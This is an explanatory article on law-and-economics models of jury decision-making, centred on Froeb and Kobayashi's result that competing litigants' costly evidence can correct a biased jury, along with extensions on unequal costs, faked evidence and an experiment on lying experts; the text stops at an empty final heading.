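# Froeb and Kobayashi's "Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian": can a jury reach accurate verdicts from evidence chosen by opposing sides?

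## The problem of judging from selected evidence

In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, the economists Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) asked whether a civil jury can reach an accurate verdict when the two sides of a lawsuit choose what evidence it sees. The jury in their model leans towards one side before the trial begins and does not realise that each side shows only the evidence that helps its own case. They found that the jury still reaches the full-information decision, the one it would make if it knew the true value of the disputed quantity, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

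### Who gathers the evidence

In an adversarial procedure, the plaintiff (the person suing) and the defendant each gather evidence through their lawyers and present it to a judge or jury that does not investigate. Trials in the United States and other common-law countries work roughly this way. In an inquisitorial procedure, which is usual in continental Europe and Japan, a neutral official, normally a judge, gathers the evidence and then decides. Real courts mix the two, since European lawyers also help develop evidence and American judges can limit what the parties present.

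The American judge and legal scholar Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, compared the pure adversarial and inquisitorial systems as two ways of organising a search for evidence. Trial lawyers earn more when they win, so they have strong reasons to look for favourable evidence and to find the holes in the other side's. An investigating judge has weaker reasons to work hard, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a judge got the facts right. But in an adversarial search two teams duplicate each other's work, and neither wants the court to know everything it found. Economists call this last problem selective production, where a party gathers evidence and shows the decision-maker only the part that helps its own side.

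Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, later described a choice between the parties' better information and the official's neutrality, and found that neither the adversarial nor the inquisitorial procedure is better in every case. Many American reformers still want more neutrality. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, write that critics of the American system probably call most often for the appointment of neutral experts to interpret evidence, especially when it is scientific or statistical.

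The case for such reforms rests partly on doubts about jurors, who are lay people, serve for one trial, and may arrive with opinions about large companies or the people who sue them. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes critics of civil juries who argue that lay people cannot handle the complex questions many trials raise, such as the size of damages in medical malpractice or product liability cases. Posner notes a common view that the rules of evidence exist mainly to protect inexperienced jurors from errors of reasoning.

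Studies of actual verdicts support these critics less than one might expect. Botelho cites studies in which judges and juries agreed at a high rate. Kobayashi and Parker (1998), in *Civil Procedure*, describe a study of product liability cases by Clermont and Eisenberg, who found that judges were more generous to plaintiffs than juries were, contrary to popular belief. Neither finding shows that juries are accurate, because a judge and a jury who heard the same one-sided evidence could agree and both be wrong. Froeb and Kobayashi assume the critics are right that jurors are prejudiced and overlook how the evidence was selected, and then examine how much these flaws distort verdicts.

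### Naive, biased and Bayesian

The three adjectives in the paper's title describe separate things. A Bayesian jury changes its beliefs in line with Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that links a prior (what one believes before seeing a piece of evidence) to a posterior (what one believes afterwards). In its simplest form the rule is a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

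The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Posner illustrates this with a shooting. Before a bystander testifies, the odds that X shot Y are 1 to 2. The bystander would say "I saw X do it" with probability 0.8 if X did it and with probability 0.1 if X did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, and after the testimony the odds that X shot Y are 4 to 1.

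A biased jury is one whose prior favours one side. In the shooting case, it might start from odds of 2 to 1 against X, where a neutral observer would start from 1 to 2. Bayes' rule allows this because it specifies only how beliefs should change in response to evidence.

A naive jury treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, although the parties selected it. Suppose the lawyer in Posner's example had interviewed ten independent bystanders, each with the same chances of accusing X as the original witness, and had called one who did. The chance that at least one of the ten would accuse X is about 0.65 if X is innocent and almost 1 if X is guilty. The likelihood ratio for finding at least one accuser is therefore only about 1.5, and the odds of guilt after the testimony are roughly 0.77 to 1, so X is more likely innocent than guilty. A jury that assumes the witness was not selected will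 multiply the prior odds by 8 and put the odds of guilt at 4 to 1.

That jury applied Bayes' rule correctly to a false belief about where the evidence came from. A jury can be naive, biased and Bayesian at once if it starts with a biased prior, bases its likelihood ratio on a naive view of the evidence, and multiplies the two correctly.

### A coin and a stock of imagined flips

Froeb and Kobayashi treat liability as a quantity instead of a yes-or-no question. In Botelho's summary of the model, a number p between 0 and 1 represents the defendant's liability, and evidence takes the form of flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Heads favour the plaintiff and tails favour the defendant. In a dispute like the one in Botelho's own model, p could be the share of defective items coming off a manufacturer's production line, with each flip representing a test of one item. Both litigants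 know p, but the jury has to estimate it.

The jury's opinion before the trial is a beta prior, a standard way of describing beliefs about an unknown proportion. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each possible value of p a weight proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

If the jury now sees h heads and t tails and takes them for a random sample, the probability of that evidence is proportional to p^h × (1−p)^t. Bayes' rule says to multiply the two expressions. The exponents add, and the result is another beta distribution, with a + h in place of a and b + t in place of b. Its mean is

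(a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

and this posterior mean is the jury's estimate of p. (It is also the best estimate for anyone who wants to keep the expected squared error as small as possible.)

Under the formula, the jury behaves as if it had already seen a heads and b tails before the trial, and it adds the real flips to these imagined ones. The ratio of a to b determines which way the jury leans at the start, and the total a + b determines how strongly its estimate resists new evidence. A jury with a = 4 and b = 1 starts with an estimate of 0.8, and so does a jury with a = 40 and b = 10. After ten tails in a row, the first jury's estimate falls to 4/15, about 0.27, while the second's falls only to 40/60, about 0.67.

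Suppose a coin has landed heads 30 times in 100 flips, and the jury has a = b = 1, so it leans neither way and is easily swayed. The plaintiff's lawyer has the full record but reports only the 30 heads. The naive jury assumes these were the only flips and estimates the frequency of heads as (1 + 30) / (2 + 30) = 31/32, or about 0.97. Without saying anything false, the lawyer has moved the estimate almost as far from the true frequency of 0.30 as it could go.

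Suppose next that the defendant's lawyer has the same record and reports the 70 tails. The jury's estimate becomes 31/102, about 0.30. The jury is still naive and doesn't know that each lawyer left something out. But each lawyer reported exactly what the other omitted, so the jury has received the whole record.

The jury's task in this example is easier than in a real trial in one respect. Both lawyers selected from the same set of flips, so their selections together had to give an accurate count. If each side had gathered its own evidence and decided when to stop, the arithmetic so far would not guarantee that the jury saw heads and tails in the right proportion.

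### Why opposed parties can inform an unsophisticated judge

Ten years before the jury paper, Milgrom and Roberts published a general argument in the *RAND Journal of Economics* for why competition between interested parties can bring out the truth. In the working-paper version, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), they examined the conventional wisdom that such competition brings out all the relevant information and found it true only under certain conditions.

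The parties present hard evidence, which they can withhold but cannot fake. Botelho gives the example of a seller who can prove that a product meets one safety standard and keep quiet about a stricter one that it fails. The buyer can check whatever the seller reports. The coin model makes the same assumption, so the jury can verify that the reported flips came from the coin but not whether other flips went unreported. This is a strong assumption, since witnesses lie and people forge documents, and other economists have dropped it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico builds a theory in which the cost of producing a piece of evidence depends on how the party actually behaved. He argues that relying on unfakeable evidence is seldom the best choice for courts, even when they can get it.

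With hard evidence, the argument for competition is that it can produce the correct decision even if the decision-maker accepts every report at face value and never wonders what is missing. Only the parties need to think strategically. If their interests are sufficiently opposed, any departure from the full-information decision that benefits one party hurts the other. The injured party has the evidence that would bring about the full-information decision, which it prefers, so it discloses that evidence. The correct decision is therefore the only one that neither party can gain by changing.

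The argument requires an injured party who knows the truth and can prove it. Competition alone does not ensure that there is an injured party at all. Two roofing firms bidding for the same job both earn more from a new roof than from a patch, so a trusting homeowner could hear them argue about slate and tile and never learn that a patch would do. Milgrom and Roberts accordingly found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A lawsuit over money is close to the ideal case for their argument, because every dollar the plaintiff gains comes from the defendant.

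A sceptical decision-maker can sometimes learn everything relevant from one interested party, without an opposing party. Suppose a seller can prove, at no cost, a product's quality grade from 1 to 10. The buyer knows this and takes silence as a sign of low quality, so a seller with a 10 will show it. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 gains by showing that too. The same reasoning continues down the scale until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure.

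The same reasoning would protect the jury from the lawyer who reported 30 heads. A sceptical juror who knows that there were 100 flips will count the missing 70 as tails and arrive at 31/102 unaided. But this works only if the juror knows the number of flips. Thirty heads could come from 40 flips or from 4,000, and a suspicious juror who has no idea which has no number to put in place of 0.97. Milgrom and Roberts similarly find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and also well informed about the relevant facts and what the parties want. Opposed parties can make up for a lack of sophistication and information, which is why the result is so attractive for juries, who may lack both.

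### Costly evidence and a stubborn jury

Botelho describes Froeb and Kobayashi as extending this analysis by making evidence costly to produce and the decision-maker biased. Both changes make the argument from opposed interests harder to defend.

Cost matters because the argument so far assumed that the injured party could correct errors for free. A party that has to pay for tests and experts will correct an error only when the gain is worth the expense, so it may leave small errors alone. Bias matters because statistical evidence never settles a question outright. If a seller proves that a product has a grade of 7, the buyer's earlier beliefs no longer matter. But a jury that sees a hundred coin flips adds them to the imagined flips that represent its prior belief, so its bias still affects its conclusion.

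If the two lawyers together show the stubborn jury (a = 40, b = 10) the full record of the earlier coin, which landed heads 30 times in 100, the jury's estimate is 70/150, or about 0.47, well above the true 0.30. To bring the estimate down to 0.30 against the plaintiff's 30 heads, the defendant would have to show about 153 tails, more than twice as many as the record contains. Getting that many tails takes around 219 flips on average, and in Froeb and Kobayashi's model the defendant pays for each flip.

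## How the model works and why the verdict comes out right

Whether the defendant will pay for those 219 flips depends on how much money a lower estimate saves. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, describe Froeb and Kobayashi's trial as one under comparative negligence. Under this rule, the defendant pays a share of the plaintiff's loss equal to the defendant's share of the fault. Everyone agrees on the size of the loss, so the only dispute is over p. If the loss is S dollars and the jury's estimate of p is 0.47, the defendant pays 0.47 × S.

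### What each side chooses

Each litigant flips the coin in private, pays c dollars per flip, and chooses when to stop. A plaintiff who gets a tail hides it and is c dollars poorer but otherwise in the same position as before. If one more head was worth pursuing before that flip, it still is. The plaintiff therefore picks a number of heads, h, and keeps flipping until they turn up, and the defendant does the same with a number of tails, t.

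A head takes 1/p flips on average, so it costs the plaintiff c/p. A tail costs the defendant c/(1−p). When p is 0.7 and a flip costs $1, a head costs about $1.43 and a tail about $3.33. The side favoured by the facts pays less for each piece of evidence, and the true value of p affects the trial only through this difference in cost. In a real case, some evidence would help neither side. Gong and McAfee, in *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules* (2000), point out that such evidence only raises the cost of each useful item, so the model can ignore it.

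The derivation below is a simplified reconstruction of the result, not Froeb and Kobayashi's own proof. It treats h and t as continuous quantities, so a side can report 6.7 heads, and it charges each side the expected cost of its evidence. Write N for the jury's whole stock of flips, imagined and real:

N = a + b + h + t

The plaintiff chooses h to make the award minus the cost of evidence as large as possible:

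S × (a + h)/N − c × h/p

The defendant chooses t to make the award plus the cost of evidence as small as possible:

S × (a + h)/N + c × t/(1−p)

Each side takes the other's choice as given. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side wants to change.

### Deriving the verdict

One more head raises the jury's estimate at the rate (b + t)/N², which is the derivative of (a + h)/N with respect to h. The rate falls as heads accumulate, so the plaintiff goes on until the next head adds only as much to the award as it costs:

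S × (b + t)/N² = c/p

One more tail lowers the estimate at the rate (a + h)/N², and the defendant stops when

S × (a + h)/N² = c/(1−p)

Dividing the defendant's condition by the plaintiff's removes S, c and N²:

(a + h)/(b + t) = p/(1−p)

Heads and tails in the jury's stock are therefore in the ratio p to 1−p, and the share of heads, which is the jury's estimate, is exactly p. Replacing b + t with (1−p)N in the plaintiff's condition then gives the size of the stock:

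N = S × p(1−p)/c

Neither answer depends on a or b. The jury's prior affects how much evidence each side reports, but it doesn't affect the estimate as long as both sides report something.

Suppose p is 0.7 but the jury's estimate is 0.8. The stock then holds four times as many heads as tails, so another tail would move the estimate four times as far as another head. A tail costs only 2.33 times as much as a head, so the defendant can move the estimate further per dollar than the plaintiff can, and they would not both stop there. At an estimate of 0.6, a tail moves the estimate only 1.5 times as far as a head but still costs 2.33 times as much, so the plaintiff can move it further per dollar. The two ratios match only when the estimate is 0.7.

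The defendant who faced the stubborn jury (a = 40, b = 10, with a true p of 0.3) will therefore pay for the 219 flips if enough money is at stake. When the stake S is about 1,111 times the cost of a flip, the equilibrium matches the earlier calculation, with 30 heads from the plaintiff and about 153 tails from the defendant. When S is 1,000 times the cost, the plaintiff reports 23 heads and the defendant 137 tails, and the estimate is again 0.30.

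### A jury with no prior

The result is easiest to understand when the jury has no prior, so that a and b are both zero. The plaintiff then reports pN heads, at 1/p flips per head, which takes N flips. The defendant reports (1−p)N tails, which also takes N flips. The plaintiff's heads and the defendant's tails come from separate runs, but because the runs are the same length, together they have the same proportions as a single complete record. The jury can therefore mistake the evidence for a random sample and still reach the right verdict. The two reports fit together because the sides have equal reasons to search, whereas those of the two lawyers earlier did so because they came from one record.

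Gong and McAfee solved this version of the model, with a stake of one dollar, in a study of settlement and legal fees. In their trial, the plaintiff's probability of winning equals the plaintiff's share of the evidence. For parties who care only about the average outcome, this is equivalent to a proportional award. They found that the plaintiff produces p²(1−p)/c of favourable evidence and the defendant p(1−p)²/c, the same amounts that the formulas above give when a and b are zero and S is 1. The plaintiff's share is therefore p, a result that Gong and McAfee credit to a 1993 version of Froeb and Kobayashi's work.

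The estimate in this reconstruction is also more precise than one from an honest sample of the same size. With S = 1000, c = 1 and p = 0.7, the jury sees 210 flips. A neutral official who made 210 flips and reported all of them would typically miss the true value by about 0.03 by chance. The litigants' reports have no such error, apart from rounding, because each side already knows p and flips until it reaches its chosen number. Luck affects only how much each side spends. In effect, the jury learns p from the decisions about when to stop, which the litigants make knowing p.

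This precision is expensive. Each side spends cN, which equals S × p(1−p), or $210 in the example. The cost per flip cancels out, so if evidence cost half as much, each side would buy twice as much. Spending is highest when the facts are evenly balanced. At p = 0.5 the two sides together spend half the amount in dispute, and the jury arrives at a number that both sides knew at the start. Gong and McAfee compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

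### A biased jury

When the jury has a prior, the equilibrium stock must contain pN heads and (1−p)N tails, whatever their source. The jury's a imagined heads count toward the pN, so the plaintiff needs to supply only the rest. The same is true for the defendant with the b imagined tails. The figures below assume a stake of $1,000, a cost of $1 per flip and a true p of 0.7.

| Jury's prior | Heads reported | Tails reported | Plaintiff's flips | Defendant's flips | Jury's estimate |
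|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 63 | 210 | 210 | 0.70 |
| a = 2, b = 8 (starts at 0.2) | 145 | 55 | 207 | 183 | 0.70 |
| a = 8, b = 2 (starts at 0.8) | 139 | 61 | 199 | 203 | 0.70 |

Before the jury that starts at 0.2, the two sides make about 390 flips in all, and the plaintiff makes more of them than the defendant. Before the jury that starts at 0.8, the defendant makes slightly more. The side that the jury underrates flips more than its opponent, and this cancels the bias. Both sides flip less than they would before a jury with no prior, but the side that the jury overrates cuts back further. The jury underrates a side when its starting estimate favours that side less than the true value p does. A jury with a = 6 and b = 4 starts at 0.6, which leans towards the plaintiff but is still too low when p is 0.7, so the plaintiff again makes more flips.

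Jury bias still affects what each side spends on evidence, even when it doesn't change the verdict. The award is $700 whether the jury favours the defendant or the plaintiff, but moving from the first jury to the second saves the plaintiff about $9 in evidence and costs the defendant $20. These sums can also have a small effect on settlements. Gong and McAfee show that parties who both know p always prefer to settle, and they assume that the parties split the savings evenly. With no prior, the plaintiff would net $490 from a trial and the defendant would lose $910, so they settle halfway between, at $700, which is the correct award. The same calculation gives about $688 before the jury that starts at 0.2 and about $702 before the jury that starts at 0.8.

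Botelho's summary of the 1996 paper says that in Froeb and Kobayashi's numerical example "the litigants always report the true value of p" and that the jury also estimates it accurately. In the derivation, both statements can be exactly true only if the jury has no prior or starts with the right estimate. Otherwise, the reports have to err in the opposite direction from the prior for the estimate to come out right. Heads make up 72.5 per cent of the 200 flips reported to the jury that starts at 0.2, and 69.5 per cent of those reported to the jury that starts at 0.8. If the litigants had reported exactly 70 per cent heads to both juries, the estimates would have been about 0.676 and 0.705.

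This correction is small when priors are weak, and Botelho may have meant only that the reports lead the jury to p, but it is large with the stubborn jury. At a stake of 1,000 times the cost of a flip, the litigants report 23 heads in 160 flips, or about 14 per cent, when the true figure is 30 per cent. An appeal judge with no prior who took that trial record at face value would put p at 0.14. Only the jury for which the parties prepared the evidence would reach the right answer from it, and the parties have to know that jury's prior.

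### When one side stays out

All of this depends on Froeb and Kobayashi's condition that both sides produce evidence. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, say the bias disappears entirely for "interior solutions", meaning equilibria in which neither side's choice is zero.

The condition can fail because a litigant cannot report a negative number of flips. Suppose the jury again has a = 2 and b = 8, p is 0.7 and each flip costs $1, but the stake falls to $50. The formula for N now gives 10.5 flips, of which 3.15 should be tails. The jury has already imagined eight tails, so the defendant produces no evidence.

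The plaintiff is now flipping alone, and stops when S × b/N² = c/p. At that point N is about 16.7 and h is about 6.7, so the jury's estimate is 8.7/16.7, or about 0.52. The award is $26 when it should be $35. The plaintiff knows the award is too low and could prove more, but raising the estimate to 0.7 would take about ten more heads, which would cost $14 and add only $9 to the award.

The size of the error depends on the stake:

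| Stake | Heads reported | Tails reported | Jury's estimate (true p = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| $50 | 6.7 | 0 | 0.52 |
| $100 | 13.7 | 0 | 0.66 |
| $200 | 27.4 | 4.6 | 0.70 |
| $1,000 | 145 | 55 | 0.70 |

Below about $18, neither side finds evidence worth buying, and the jury's prejudice alone decides the verdict. Between $18 and about $127, only the plaintiff produces evidence, and the jury's estimate rises towards the true value without reaching it. Above $127, both sides produce evidence and the estimate is correct.

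In general, both sides take part when

pN > a and (1−p)N > b, where N = S × p(1−p)/c

In words, each side's share of the stock must be larger than the amount the jury has already imagined for it. When only one side stays out, the error always favours that side, because a side stays out exactly when the jury's prior already gives it more evidence than it would have chosen to produce.

The condition is harder to meet when the jury has a stronger prior. A jury with a = 10 and b = 40 also starts at 0.2, but the stake has to exceed about $635 before the defendant produces any evidence. The condition is also harder to meet when p is near 0 or 1, because p(1−p) is then close to zero. If p is 0.99 and the jury has the weak prior a = b = 1, tails are so expensive to find that the defendant produces no evidence when the stake is below about $10,000. The resulting error is small, though, since with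 $1,000 at stake the plaintiff's evidence alone brings the jury's estimate to about 0.97. Serious errors occur when the jury has a strong prior that is far from the truth and the stake is too small to justify the cost of correcting it.

Farmer and Pecorino extended the model to include the plaintiff's decision whether to file a case and the defendant's decision whether to contest it. They found that strong jury priors tend to lower the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and that defendants contest. This could happen because a favourable prior lets a party spend less on evidence, as in the earlier example, even when its case is weak. So a prior could influence which disputes a jury hears even if the jury decided each of them correctly.

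### The paper's example and its conclusions

Froeb and Kobayashi illustrated their result with a numerical example covering several values of p and several jury priors. According to Botelho, the jury estimated p accurately throughout. She also notes that the litigants could not decline to produce evidence. The example therefore shows competition correcting a range of biases when litigants do produce evidence, but not how often they would choose to.

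Froeb and Kobayashi concluded from these results that criticisms of juries based on jurors' bias or use of simple rules of thumb may be overstated. They also stressed the potential importance of evidence that competing parties produce. The derivation supports both points for large disputes. The jury in the model only counts heads and tails, adds them to its prejudices and takes a ratio, and this is enough for an accurate verdict when each side has good reason to keep searching. The support is weaker for small claims. A homeowner with a $5,000 complaint against a builder might have to pay an engineer $2,000 for a single inspection, so S is only 2.5 times c. Even at p = 0.5, N would then be about 0.6, less than one flip. With a prior as weak as a = b = 1, neither side would produce any evidence, and the jury would decide the case on the opinion it already held.

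## Which assumptions the result depends on

A large stake leads both sides to produce evidence, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate verdict. The derivation also assumes that the plaintiff and the defendant have the same cost per coin flip and the same amount to win or lose, which is rarely true of real litigants.

### Unequal costs and stakes

Suppose a flip costs the plaintiff c_P and the defendant c_D. Each side still stops when the next piece of evidence is worth only what it costs, but dividing one stopping condition by the other no longer removes the costs:

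estimated odds = p/(1−p) × c_D/c_P

When p is 0.7, the true odds, p divided by 1 − p, are 7 to 3. If the plaintiff pays twice as much per flip as the defendant, the jury's estimated odds fall to 7 to 6, and its estimate of p falls to about 0.54. Raising the stake doesn't correct the error, because both sides then buy more evidence in the same proportions.

Unequal stakes have the same effect, since the odds are also multiplied by the ratio of the plaintiff's stake to the defendant's. If a manufacturer expects the verdict to decide nine other similar claims, it has ten times as much to lose as the plaintiff has to win, and the estimate drops from 0.7 to about 0.19. Contingency fees, which are common in the United States, can create a smaller mismatch. A plaintiff's lawyer who pays for the evidence and keeps a third of the award has only a third of the defendant's stake, which gives an estimate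 of 0.44.

Distortion comes only from cost differences unrelated to the facts, such as one side's better access to documents. The distortion is smaller in lopsided cases. At p = 0.95, the jury's estimate is still 0.90 when evidence costs the plaintiff twice as much as the defendant.

Legal rules can create unequal costs between litigants who start out equal. Gong and McAfee added a loser-pays rule to their version of the model, so the loser repays some or all of the winner's legal costs. The side with the stronger case expects to recover more of its spending, which in effect makes its evidence cheaper. With p = 0.7, the plaintiff's chance of winning under their equations is 77 per cent when the loser repays half the winner's costs, and 87.5 per cent when the loser repays 80 per cent. As repayment approaches the full amount, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent, unless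 p is exactly 0.5, in which case the two sides remain even.

Gong and McAfee point out that full repayment of legal costs is rare. English and Canadian courts, for instance, allow only "necessary and proper" costs, which are usually much less than the lawyers charged. Gong and McAfee also found some support for the usual argument for loser-pays rules, that they discourage weak claims. But a rule that discourages a plaintiff with p = 0.3 also gives that plaintiff less at trial than the correct award, which is 30 per cent of the loss.

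A judge with more control over the evidence might limit the damage that unequal resources cause. *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025) assumes that the main difference between the two systems is that an inquisitorial judge has more power to restrain the parties' slanted presentations. In the model, the adversarial system produces better settlements when the parties are evenly matched, but the inquisitorial system does better once one side has more than a moderate advantage in costs or resources, because the judge can restrain the stronger party.

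### Bias in reading the evidence

The jury in Froeb and Kobayashi's model has a biased prior but counts every coin flip correctly. Farmer and Pecorino modeled a different form of bias and found that it generally affects the outcome. According to Botelho, the jury's bias in their model multiplies the evidence instead of adding to it. The model also has scale effects, so an argument's persuasive force need not grow in proportion to the amount of evidence behind it.

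A simpler example shows why multiplication matters. Suppose the jury has no prior but counts each head twice, and p is 0.5. Each head then moves the estimate as far as two would have, as if heads cost the plaintiff half as much. The estimated odds double from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67.

With $1,000 at stake and each flip costing $1, each side in this example reports about 111 results, compared with 125 if the jury counted properly. Unlike a biased prior, double counting makes both sides cut back equally, so the evidence stays balanced and none of the jury's error in reading it is corrected. The jury would also reach 0.67 if a neutral official gave it 111 heads and 111 tails.

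Competition can make the error worse than that. If the loser repays half the winner's costs, the plaintiff expects to recover more because the jury favours it. The plaintiff therefore searches harder for evidence, and the estimate rises to 0.73. This agrees with Farmer and Pecorino's finding that a loser-pays rule may worsen the effects of a strong jury bias. Botelho reports that they also found that, under such a rule, a party with the facts against it and the jury on its side spends more than its opponent.

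A jury that applies Bayes' rule to coin flips has no reason to count heads twice, so Froeb and Kobayashi's result covers the only kind of prejudice their Bayesian jury can have. But real jurors may not follow Bayes' rule. Someone who distrusts large companies might count each tail reported by a company's witnesses as half a tail, which produces the same estimate as counting each head twice.

### A court that chooses what to rely on

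Botelho objected to the jury being passive. In her model, the court chooses whose evidence to use, aiming to estimate the share of defective products as accurately as possible. It can rely on the plaintiff, the defendant, both, or neither, or pay for its own sample, which represents a court-appointed expert. Each litigant tests one or two items and reports a number of defects.

When the litigants knew the true share of defective products, the verdict did not depend on it. Whether that share was 20, 50 or 80 per cent, a court with a prior estimate of 0.2 ended at 0.17, one that started at 0.5 stayed there, and one that started at 0.8 ended at 0.83. The court that started at 0.2 relied on the defendant, who tested two items and reported no defects. With a = 2 and b = 8, its final estimate was 2/(2 + 8 + 2), or 0.17.

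Botelho took this as evidence that Froeb and Kobayashi's result is highly sensitive to how the decision-maker interprets reports. But another difference between their models is enough to explain the finding. The court in her model can check how many items a litigant tested but not what the tests found, so reporting two defects costs a litigant the same whether defects are common or rare. The litigants' choices therefore cannot depend on the truth, and the court can learn it only by sampling for itself, which it never chose to do in these examples.

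The two-item limit, which Botelho imposed for lack of computing power, is also severe. Her stake was 1,000 times the cost of a test. In the earlier derivation, with a = 2, b = 8 and a true share of 0.2, a stake of that size leads the plaintiff to report 30 defects and the defendant to report 120 sound items. Botelho says her examples can show only what is possible, not what holds in general.

A court that chooses its method strategically can still use the naive one in equilibrium. When both sides produce hard evidence and know p, the naive estimate equals p, so a court that cared only about accuracy and understood exactly how the litigants were behaving would have no reason to calculate anything else. Other equilibria may also exist.

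In Botelho's second set of examples, the litigants no longer knew the truth and had only their own priors, and some of them reported evidence that hurt their own case. In one example, the court and the defendant both had a prior of 0.2 and the plaintiff had a prior of 0.5. The plaintiff tested two items and reported no defects. A report closer to the court's opinion kept the court from ignoring the plaintiff and listening only to the defendant. In 7 of the 27 combinations of priors, the court preferred to appoint an expert.

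Litigants could learn p as they prepare for trial. Gong and McAfee assume this in a version of their model where each side begins with a single private clue. Without fee-shifting, the expected award at trial is still p, and their not knowing p at first affects only which cases settle and for how much. The assumption that litigants learn p is more convincing for a dispute over a production line, which both sides can test repeatedly, than for one over the value of lost health.

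### Evidence that needs interpreting

Unlike a coin flip, a set of medical records or market prices may not have an obvious meaning. In the model by Froeb and colleagues, everyone has the same evidence, and each side offers a statistical model to explain it. The court compares how probable each statistical model makes the observed evidence (its likelihood) and awards the damages that the winning one implies.

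If the court ranks likelihoods perfectly, both sides offer the single most likely interpretation. If the plaintiff exaggerates, the defendant can propose an interpretation that is more likely and would cost the defendant less. The defendant faces the same risk. The court only has to recognise which of the two interpretations is more likely.

People are imperfect at judging which of two interpretations is more likely. Froeb and colleagues cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that the smallest change in odds people could reasonably perceive was from even to about 5 to 4. If a court sometimes picks the less likely interpretation, exaggeration becomes worthwhile, because an extreme claim has some chance of winning.

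In the paper's worked example, the evidence is two observations, 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the most likely interpretation, damages are 0.349. The plaintiff claims 0.507 and wins with probability 0.43, and the defendant claims 0.253. The average award is 0.362, which is slightly too high. The plaintiff benefits because the evidence lies in the lower half of the scale, which leaves more room to exaggerate upwards. The plaintiff also proposes a model with a wider spread, in effect arguing that the evidence isn't very informative, which makes an extreme claim seem more plausible.

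The average error of 0.013 is small, but a court that must choose between the two claims awards either 0.507 or 0.253, so a single award typically differs from the court's average by about 0.13. Awarding an average of the two claims, weighted by each side's chance of winning, would remove that variation and leave only the 0.013 bias.

More evidence reduces both problems. Froeb and colleagues simulated cases with between 2 and 100 observations and found that the bias faded as the number grew, because exaggeration is easier to detect in a large body of evidence. The bias also disappears as the court gets better at comparing likelihoods. The result for the naive jury is therefore fairly safe when there is plenty of clear evidence, but less so when the case depends on a few ambiguous facts. Froeb and colleagues leave open how a contest over interpretation would change the earlier contest to produce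 evidence.

### Evidence that can be faked

The result weakens more if the parties can lie. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, studied two informed parties with opposed interests who advise a decision-maker choosing between two options. The decision-maker learns the truth if the parties cannot lie, but learns nothing from them if lying has no downside. Between these extremes, when a party loses more by telling a bigger lie, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the decision-maker learns only part of what the parties know. Vaccari also found equilibria with consistently correct decisions, but they require the decision-maker to believe that a party who makes an unexpected report has deliberately harmed its own case.

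Costly lying can also keep one or both sides from testifying. In a model by Emons and Fluet (2020), the parties can pay to distort their evidence. If the evidence strongly favours one party, only that party testifies, and it exaggerates. If the evidence is close to what the decision-maker already believed, neither party testifies. The parties never both testify, so the model never meets Froeb and Kobayashi's condition that both sides produce evidence.

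Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested how people behave when experts can lie. In their experiment, 324 university students answered maths problems from a college entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second limit. Students earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and earned nothing for a blank. Some students worked alone. Others first received advice from two fellow students, whom the experimenters had picked at random and shown the correct answer.

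One of these experts gained 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who answered incorrectly. The other had the opposite incentives. The students knew this but did not know which expert was which, and either expert could lie. In theory the advice was worthless, because students could not tell whom to believe when the experts disagreed, and even when the experts agreed, both statements might be false.

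| Condition | Change in experts' truthfulness | Change in students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | (baseline) | +14* |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 | +51 |
| $5 penalty for lying | +45 | +50 |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
| 50% chance of verification | +5* | +23 |
| 50% chance of verification, $1 penalty if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Certain verification | +22* | +54 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11* | +44 |

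The figures are estimated changes in percentage points, adjusted for problem difficulty and the students' backgrounds. Changes in truthfulness are measured against competition alone, and changes in accuracy against students working without advice. An asterisk means the change's 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

Boudreau and McCubbins's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that competition by itself produces enough truth-telling to improve decisions. Competition alone raised students' accuracy by 37 points when both experts gave the right answer, but otherwise had no statistically significant effect. Students evidently trusted experts who agreed, which worked because the experts lied together only twice. But when both gave the right answer, the expert who profited from students' mistakes had told the truth anyway.

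Penalties helped much more. Even a $1 penalty was enough, although a successful lie could earn the dishonest expert $5.50 with the usual 11 students. Verification meant the experimenter replaced false statements with true ones before the students saw them, so it is unsurprising that guaranteed verification helped. A 50 per cent chance of verification did little to make the experts more honest unless it was combined with a fine. Perjury laws and cross-examination are rough equivalents in court, though neither catches every lie.

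The exchange of reasons is the closest of these conditions to a trial with hard evidence. Each expert could give up to three reasons and reply to the other. The expert who wanted wrong answers always lied and the other always told the truth, yet the students' accuracy rose by 44 points. A student who cannot tell which expert is honest may still be able to follow a line of algebra and see that it is correct. The argument is then hard evidence, even though the experts' recommendations aren't. A juror can seldom check a toxicologist's reasoning this way.

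### The extremes or the average

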